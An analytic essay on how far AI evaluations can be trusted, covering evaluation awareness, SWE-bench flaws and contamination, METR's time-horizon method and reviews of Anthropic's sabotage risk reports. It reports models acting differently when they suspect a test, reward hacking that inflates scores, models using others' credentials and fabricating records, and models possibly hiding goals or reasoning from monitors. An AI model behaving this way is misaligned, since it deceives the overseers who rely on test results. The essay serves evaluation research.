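Anthropic used a judge model to score internal readouts from its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released that autumn. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts scored high, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. A high score is supposed to mean that awareness shaped a real choice. cheema objects that the card gives little information on whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is sound. An experiment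 would also be stronger evidence that awareness shaped a choice than a judge model's score is.

peralice ran a small experiment of this kind on one honeypot, adding a line to the prompt that called the task part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53. The 34 per cent may itself be too low, because the model could already have suspected a test without the extra line. If it did so in half of those runs and cheated in 7 per cent of them, it must have cheated in 61 per cent of the rest. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

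Recognition can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how often six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs and 5 to 24 per cent of real cases. Yet all six heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

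Success seems to have depended on what a model thought the test was about. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test concerned warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly. If the findings hold, however, a correction that always assumes worse behaviour in real use would sometimes adjust results in the wrong direction.

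### Realistic tests and monitoring of real use

If a model takes a test to be real, the result needs no correction for test awareness. Anthropic's auditor filters out some implausible scenarios, and without the filter Sonnet 4.5's awareness scores were about 25 per cent higher. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed level on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

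Rewording a test prompt takes little effort, but it doesn't change the situation the prompt describes, and an unguarded chance to commit a crime looks suspicious however naturally it is worded. OpenAI has found that inconsistent tool outputs can reveal to a model that it is in a simulation, even one built from real conversations, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Developers must therefore keep rebuilding their tests, which makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. Tests built from real conversations also require access to users' data.

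Monitoring real use requires no simulation. Anthropic had another model check about a tenth of Sonnet 4.5's actions while staff used it for ordinary programming. The checks found occasional risky steps, no attempts to hide them, and no increase over earlier models. This is better evidence about common faults than any staged test, but it is weak evidence about rare ones. If a model takes one harmful action, a 10 per cent sample will miss it nine times out of ten. If it takes five, there is a 41 per cent chance that the sample will include at least one, and the monitor still has to recognise it. Commenters in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment* add that a scheming model would do best to misbehave only very rarely.

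Monitoring also tends to find harm after it has happened, and the extreme situations that worry evaluators seldom arise in a short pilot. It does not entirely avoid the problem of models taking a task for a test either, since OpenAI's models sometimes mentioned being evaluated during real work.

OpenAI combines fixed tests and monitoring with AI agents that are given a lot of computing power to search for failures. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. But as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports, such audits can't show how often a failure occurs in real use. For rare and serious misbehaviour, a developer still has to rely on staged tests. To claim that a model fails at most once in 10,000 cases, the developer would need about 30,000 independent passes on tests that the model took to be real. If the model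 recognised 90 per cent of the tests, the developer would need about 300,000 passes in total.

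## What a SWE-bench Verified score measures

A coding benchmark looks easier to trust than a safety test because a computer can check whether a program works. SWE-bench Verified, on which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes showed signs of recognising a test, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, a user's bug report or feature request, that a developer has since dealt with. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code.

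Hidden tests grade the model's patch. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch has to pass all of them for the problem to count as solved, and the model's score is the share of problems it solves.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the company worked with the creators of SWE-bench, an earlier set in which many tasks were unfair, to choose the problems. Three software developers rated each of 1,699 problems, and 68.3 per cent were removed because at least one developer raised a serious objection. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2 per cent on the new set and 16 per cent on the old one.

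### Three claims from one score

Suppose a model scores 80 per cent. People may take this to support any of three claims:

- The model passes the tests for 80 per cent of these problems.
- It can fix about 80 per cent of issues like these.
- It can do most of a software engineer's work.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or tendency it is named after. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for psychological tests, because nobody can check a personality score against the personality itself. Samuel Messick later argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. On his view, one interpretation of a SWE-bench Verified score can be valid while another is not.

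Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, list several kinds of evidence for construct validity. Content validity requires the tasks to cover all the important parts of the ability, and predictive validity requires scores to predict later performance. Convergent validity requires scores to agree with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity requires them not to agree with tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both to 56 benchmarks.

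The claim that a model passes the tests is the easiest to check, because other people can run them. The Center for AI Safety did this for a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4. But the score also depends on the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33 per cent in Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), while its developer reported 57.6 per cent with a different scaffold.

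### Correct fixes that fail

A model's score shows how well it fixes issues only if the tests accept correct patches and reject wrong ones. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, the company describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI concluded that 59.4 per cent had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

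- In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that the description left out. In one case the original developer had fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the model sees only one of them.
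- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

Of the 138 problems, 59.4 per cent is 82, or about 16 per cent of the full set of 500. If the tests for those 82 rejected every correct solution, a model that hadn't seen the answers could pass at most 418 problems, or about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

The real loss is probably smaller, because a flawed test usually rejects some correct patches and accepts others. For example, a model may choose the required function name by following the project's conventions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, though it may have memorized some of the answers. A score above 84 per cent therefore wouldn't prove that a model had been trained on the answers.

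METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has evidence that the tests rarely reject good patches. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found valid patches for only one of them. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19 per cent. This result is also compatible with OpenAI's, because OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a correct patch, while METR counted how often one had. Even a bad test will correctly reject a patch from a model that misunderstood the issue.

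The same flaws matter more as models improve. A model that scores 50 per cent fails 250 problems, most of them probably because of its own mistakes. A model that scores 80.9 per cent fails about 95, and the 82 flawed problems could account for most of those failures.

Estimates of how many problems are flawed also depend on who examines them and how thoroughly. Brand and Denain had examined 40 of the 85 problems that five leading systems all failed, and judged 14 of those 40 invalid. From this they estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the whole set was flawed. Every problem in OpenAI's audit had already passed the 2024 screening.

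### Answers seen in training

The problems and their solutions are public, so developers may have trained models on them, which evaluators call contamination. To test for this, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem with its solution and had it prompt three other models for up to 15 turns. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some problem descriptions or human-written patches. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a problem's description and patch when given only the problem's identification number.

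This is strong evidence that these models had seen some of the problems. It doesn't show how many points they gained as a result, and OpenAI published examples rather than an estimate. Some of the recalled answers were also easy to work out. Gemini's answer replaces the end of a search pattern in two lines, which a good model could have done without having seen the problem.

OpenAI says models that have seen a problem are more likely to solve it, and concludes that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real-world ability. That conclusion goes further than the published evidence. A better test would compare scores on the old problems with scores on new ones of equal difficulty. Bean and colleagues cite such a comparison for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in which performance dropped significantly on new questions of the same kind. The *CleanScore* simulations showed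 that even a comparison like this can miss an advantage of ten points.

### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks are longer and more realistic. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken (27.4 per cent of the public tasks), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent).

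The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If every patch had failed on the 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken, no model could have scored above 66 per cent. A score of 80.3 per cent is about 587 tasks, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 of the 249. Some of its patches may have been correct and happened to fit an overly strict test. Others may have been incomplete but passed because some tests barely check the requested feature. The engineers chose such weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1 per cent.

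A broken task can therefore raise or lower a score. The February audit was unlikely to find overly lenient tests, because OpenAI had selected problems that o3 often failed. Someone has to read the passing patches to find the wrong ones.

### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches by five models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. For instance, a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate of 50 per cent.

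After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points without it. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

Some rejections were about style, but in other cases the patch broke other code or didn't solve the issue. METR also tried a looser standard that counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the automated tests.

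METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports a smaller comparison with a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38 per cent of attempts at 18 tasks from two other projects. METR's staff read 15 of its patches and found none that a project could accept unchanged, including the four that had passed the tests. They estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that passed.

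These results are good evidence that a score of 80 per cent does not mean a model can fix 80 per cent of such issues unaided. They are weaker evidence about what models could do with help, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a review. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the problems, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Maintainers also accepted a larger share of patches from newer models, so the benchmark scores were tracking some real improvement, though acceptance rates may have risen more slowly than the scores.

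### From small fixes to a job

The benchmark leaves out much of an engineer's work. Brand and Denain report that 87 per cent of the problems are bug fixes and that developers expected about 90 per cent to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half of the problems come from one project, Django, a framework for building websites. The selection process also favoured clear descriptions and changes that tests could check, whereas engineers often have to work out what a vague request means or design something new.

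The claim that a model can do most of an engineer's work therefore lacks content validity even if the tests are sound. It has also been a poor prediction. In early 2025, when the best models could solve 40 to 52 per cent of the benchmark, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI. Newer models may well do better, but showing that would require another study of people at work rather than a higher benchmark score.

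### Which repairs help

SWE-bench Verified is more realistic than most benchmarks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4 per cent came with evidence that they measured what their creators claimed, and only 16.0 per cent had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These percentages are rough because pairs of experts rating the same paper agreed only moderately, and the review may have missed benchmarks that companies release themselves.

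Keeping problems private reduces contamination but doesn't prevent errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by experts, nearly all of them private. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the benchmark's operator, the research group Epoch AI, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the set. A news-feed summary, Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, reports that scores rose but the models' rankings stayed broadly similar. A flawed benchmark may still show which of two models is better, even when it can't show how good either one is.

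Having experts recheck the problems corrects errors, provided they look at successes as well as failures. If they remove only tests that are too strict, scores can only go up, even if some old passes were undeserved. Inflated scores mislead people deciding whether to buy a model. OpenAI also used SWE-bench Verified to judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, and for that purpose a score that is too low is the more serious mistake.

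Error bars show how much a score might change with a different sample of problems. For a score p on n independent problems,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 80 per cent on 500 problems, the standard error is 1.8 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 76.5 to 83.5 per cent. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. Adding problems would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct for flawed tests.

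Checking scores against an external criterion, such as the maintainers' decisions, tests the interpretation directly. This is expensive and imperfect, since the maintainers turned down a third of the human patches their own projects had accepted. But of these repairs, only this one could have revealed how many passing patches a project would reject. A developer could have maintainers review a random sample of passing patches with each new model and publish the acceptance rate next to the score.

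OpenAI's own models compete on the benchmarks it audits. According to METR, Anthropic's models led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history, so OpenAI may have had something to gain by retiring it. But OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" too, although the page still gives the earlier error estimate of 5 to 10 per cent. Outsiders can check OpenAI's examples because the issues, tests and human patches are public. They can't do the same for most of FrontierMath. OpenAI funded that benchmark, and part of it is accessible only to OpenAI and Epoch AI.

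## Predicting from METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled people's working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This measure has no fixed ceiling, whereas a SWE-bench Verified score can't rise above 100 per cent and doesn't show how long the solved problems would have taken a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also extrapolated the trend to models that had not yet been trained, forecasting that AI systems would within five years automate many tasks that take a person a month, if the results held for real software work.

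### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR gets from tasks to a trend in five steps:

1. Software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and an automatic scorer marks every run as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the logarithm of task length rises.
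4. The length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's horizon.
5. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve in step 3 as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and the left side is the log-odds of success. Stronger models have a higher α, and the log-odds fall by β each time the task length doubles. At p = 0.5 the log-odds are 0, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

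Any two points on such a curve determine the rest. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, as listed in *The Autonomous Frontier*, and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. The log-odds of success are 0 at 50 per cent and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 at 80 per cent. The 50 per cent horizon is 10.7 times as long as the 80 per cent horizon, or 3.42 doublings, so β = 1.39/3.42 ≈ 0.41.

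| Time the task takes a person | Success predicted for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 7 seconds | 99% |

The last row is an extrapolation. The suite contains tasks that take people only seconds, but METR has not established a 99 per cent success rate on them. The 7-second figure depends entirely on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape far out in the tail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve, in which the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. If that amount is 4 hours 49 minutes, the success rate is 99 per cent for tasks of about 4 minutes, which is 36 times as long as 7 seconds.

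The formula for tests without failures requires about 300 independent tasks of the same length, all completed successfully, to show a 99 per cent success rate with 95 per cent confidence. METR's current suite has 228 tasks of all lengths. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99 per cent horizon and adds that a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

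Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for five hours. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so the model doesn't have a 50% chance on every five-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again therefore helps with only some of the tasks it fails.

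### Few long tasks, and estimated times

Leading models now solve most of the suite, so their horizons depend on a handful of the longest tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January and raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 per cent of tasks across the whole suite have an expert's estimate of the human time instead of a valid measurement. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

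The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. The estimate for the next leading model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, was "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for it and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR now labels all estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

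Mistakes and choices in the fitting also affect the estimates, though less. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted coefficients from becoming too large. The correction lowered time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, according to METR's research note on modelling assumptions from the same month. That change is small compared with an interval whose upper end is twelve times its lower end.

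The human completion times are a separate source of error. METR thinks they are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project, because the people it hires start with no background. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in these times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

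The doubling time is so stable because multiplying every human time by the same factor raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. An error factor that grows with task length would change the slope. Suppose METR times one-hour tasks correctly but records eight-hour tasks as taking sixteen hours. If models took 16 months to progress from the one-hour tasks to the eight-hour ones, their horizon would appear to have doubled four times, or every 4 months, when it had doubled only three times, or every 5.3 months. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible cause, that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, and says that testing for it requires data METR hasn't released.

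Nguyen and Fithian found a related problem when they let difficulty depend more flexibly on human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's, but the improvement came mostly from GPT-4-era models. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results.

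### How to score a model that cheats

Some models get the scorer to record a success without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before settling the score. How METR treats the cheating has made little difference for most models, but for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, assessed in June 2026, it changed the horizon from 11.3 hours to 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

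The lowest figure counts cheating as failure and the highest counts it as success. The middle one is roughly what one would expect if the runs with cheating were left out. The gap is so wide partly because the curves are shallow. With Opus 4.5's slope, raising the success rate on 11.3-hour tasks from 50 to 86 per cent would be enough to move the horizon from 11.3 to 270 hours.

The 11.3-hour estimate is the most useful figure for someone who wants the work done, because a faked result is no use to them. As a measure of ability it may be too low, since the model might have completed some of the tasks without cheating. The middle figure leaves out the runs where the model cheated. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that suited it, and the estimate is too high. The largest figure measures how well the model satisfies the scorer. The middle and largest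 figures are also far beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take people about 30 hours, so the data could directly support only the 11.3-hour figure.

### Forecasts against results

The doubling time has depended heavily on which models go into the fit. METR's January 2026 values use the enlarged suite:

| Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original suite | About 7 months |
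| Since 2019, enlarged suite | About 196 days |
| Since 2023, enlarged suite | 131 days |
| Since 2024, enlarged suite | 89 days |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and has a horizon of about an hour on the enlarged suite. Starting from there, doubling every seven months predicts a horizon of 3.3 hours for the leading model one year later, doubling every four months predicts 8 hours, and doubling every 89 days predicts 17 hours. Opus 4.6 came out a year later with a horizon of 12 hours. The seven-month rate was too slow, because 3.3 hours is below the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6. The other two predictions fall inside that interval, so this one model isn't enough to tell which rate is closer.

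Kwa and colleagues had already noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024, and their five-year forecast now looks cautious. o3's time horizon is 110 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take another 6.5 doublings, which would last until early 2029 at seven months per doubling, or mid-2027 at four.

METR defends its exponential trend by pointing out that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve, and that nothing suggested growth was slowing. That comparison is over a year old. If the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about three or four, a single exponential no longer fits the whole series well, and anyone who extends the trend has to choose which part of it to extend.

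Forecasts of the time horizon have tended to be too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she thought this was much too conservative because Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

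Cotra's change of mind was reasonable, but METR's later figures can't show whether it was right. METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is compatible with her original median. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below her 20th percentile if cheating counts as failure, and above her 80th under either of the other two scoring rules. A forecast of the horizon can be tested only if the forecaster specifies the task suite and scoring rule in advance.

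Error bands around the trend often leave out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) projects when the horizon will reach a working week, month and year, and calculates ranges by repeatedly resampling the models. As the paper acknowledges, those ranges don't include the task uncertainty. The fit also follows METR's rule of omitting models with horizons above 16 hours, so it uses no data from the range being projected.

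### The same models on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and an automatic scorer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, compares METR's time-horizon chart with figures from inside AI companies. The task length at which models succeeded 80 per cent of the time was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

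Those multiples exaggerate the fault in METR's measurements because they compare real work with an extrapolation. The highest 80 per cent horizon METR had measured was about 4 hours, for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure. Part of that gap is expected, since an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time METR's testers take. But OpenAI was probably using newer models than Mythos Preview, so the gap could be more than 15 times if both figures were for the same model.

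The critique also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the chart implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has data that partly support this. From March to October, agents' estimated success on the company's own research tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. One can draw METR's type of curve through each month's two points by placing the groups at their middle lengths, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

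| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50 per cent horizon doubled every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved because the curve became flatter. METR found very similar trends at the two levels on its own tasks. Two data points for each month are weak evidence, especially for the 80 per cent horizon, because 80 per cent is well outside their range. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some progress. But if the pattern is right, the chart was a fair guide to how fast models were improving at difficult work, though a poor guide to when people could leave them to do it unchecked.

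METR has never claimed that a horizon transfers directly to a job. On its tracker, METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate a day's work, that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. METR's study of SWE-bench patches also found this last difference. These warnings answer the charge that METR misled anyone about its tasks, but they include no method for converting a horizon into hours of real work, which is what most people who cite the chart want.

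### A property of the model or of the suite

Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon relative to a particular distribution of tasks, so the claim "Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes" is incomplete unless it specifies that distribution. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to around 3 hours when METR changed its task suite, though the model stayed the same.

A realist can still hold that each model has an underlying ability and that the horizon measures it. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis gives this view some support. Their statistical model estimates a single ability score for each AI from all its results. Once rescaled, those scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good plot of ability on this suite, with somewhat misleading labels in minutes and hours.

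On the realist reading, a model that improves on METR's tasks should also improve at other work, although each kind of work would need its own conversion into hours. An instrumentalist treats the horizon only as a convenient summary, expecting it to predict success on similar tasks but taking no view about other kinds of work.

The evidence from other fields is mixed. METR says it found similar exponential trends, at different levels, in areas such as self-driving and computer use, though much of the data was weaker (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025). In video understanding, however, the time a task takes people was a poor guide to whether a model would succeed. Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. One number per model can't capture the differences between tasks even within OpenAI's research, where agents succeeded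 on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

METR widened its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgment. When they designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are evidence against a single ability that carries over to all research work,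 but they are compatible with a narrower ability that covers tasks a computer can check, which are also the tasks on which developers can most easily train models.

Even that narrower realism wouldn't justify extending the trend. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so the straight line is a pattern it observed across models, and the method doesn't explain why the pattern should continue. Extending the line to month-long tasks also assumes that difficulty will keep rising with human time as it has so far. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect this in advance, given that the relationship already flattens between 2 and 30 minutes. If it flattened again past 30 hours, models could move from week-long to month-long tasks very quickly, and if it steepened, they could stall. In either case, the same line would fit everything measured up to that point.

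## What outside reviewers can check in developers' risk reports

METR can measure a model's time horizon itself once it has access to the model. Outsiders find it much harder to check the claim that a model poses little risk of misalignment (acting on aims its developer did not intend), because most of the evidence is inside the company. Developers present this evidence in system cards, which accompany new models, and in risk reports, which argue for a risk rating. Most readers can't verify either document, so they have to decide whether to take the developer's word.

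### A pilot report and one interview

In its pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means misaligned actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work on the report, which drew on information from hundreds of people. Anthropic considered nine routes to sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models. It relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

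According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, samples from the alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of capability. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its own assessment would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing about bad intentions in its reasoning. A model penalised for this might learn to leave such thoughts out, and people monitoring the reasoning would miss them.

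Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is the most useful thing the review is known to have done. Anthropic seems to have been mistaken about its own training rather than lying, and to have checked only because METR asked a specific question.

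METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with the beliefs of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five of the relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong and would say so, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would expose the error 20 per cent of the time, and ten interviews would expose it 89 per cent of the time. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing power behind its models had grown, and it had to assume that many other answers were given in good faith. It acknowledged that the process would not withstand a developer who tried to game it.

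METR accepted the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. It thought Opus 4 might conceal misaligned aims without ever writing about them, and might recognise when its alignment was being tested. It also thought that finding a planted objective in an auditing game gave little evidence about subtler faults. These objections did not change its verdict, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable, a reason that gets weaker with each new model.

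### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating in February 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions about the case for it and again agreed with the rating. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also gives a verdict on each supporting claim. METR agreed that Anthropic's alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, but was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden such goals from the assessment. The lack of evidence means little if the model could have hidden them.

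While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. Anthropic's assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour of this sort, so METR thought the assessment might have missed other kinds too.

Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job was a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could be made to do so within three months. At first, three had thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them. It would have been fairer to question all 16 again, including the eleven whose first answers supported Anthropic's conclusion.

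In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). It found the evidence inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had known only what the section contained.

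METR's agreement with a rating therefore doesn't show that the developer's argument supports it. The conclusion here needed outside evidence, which may not be available in time for the next model. METR also based its verdict on sabotage partly on the public having used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, but a developer has to decide whether to release a model before any such record exists.

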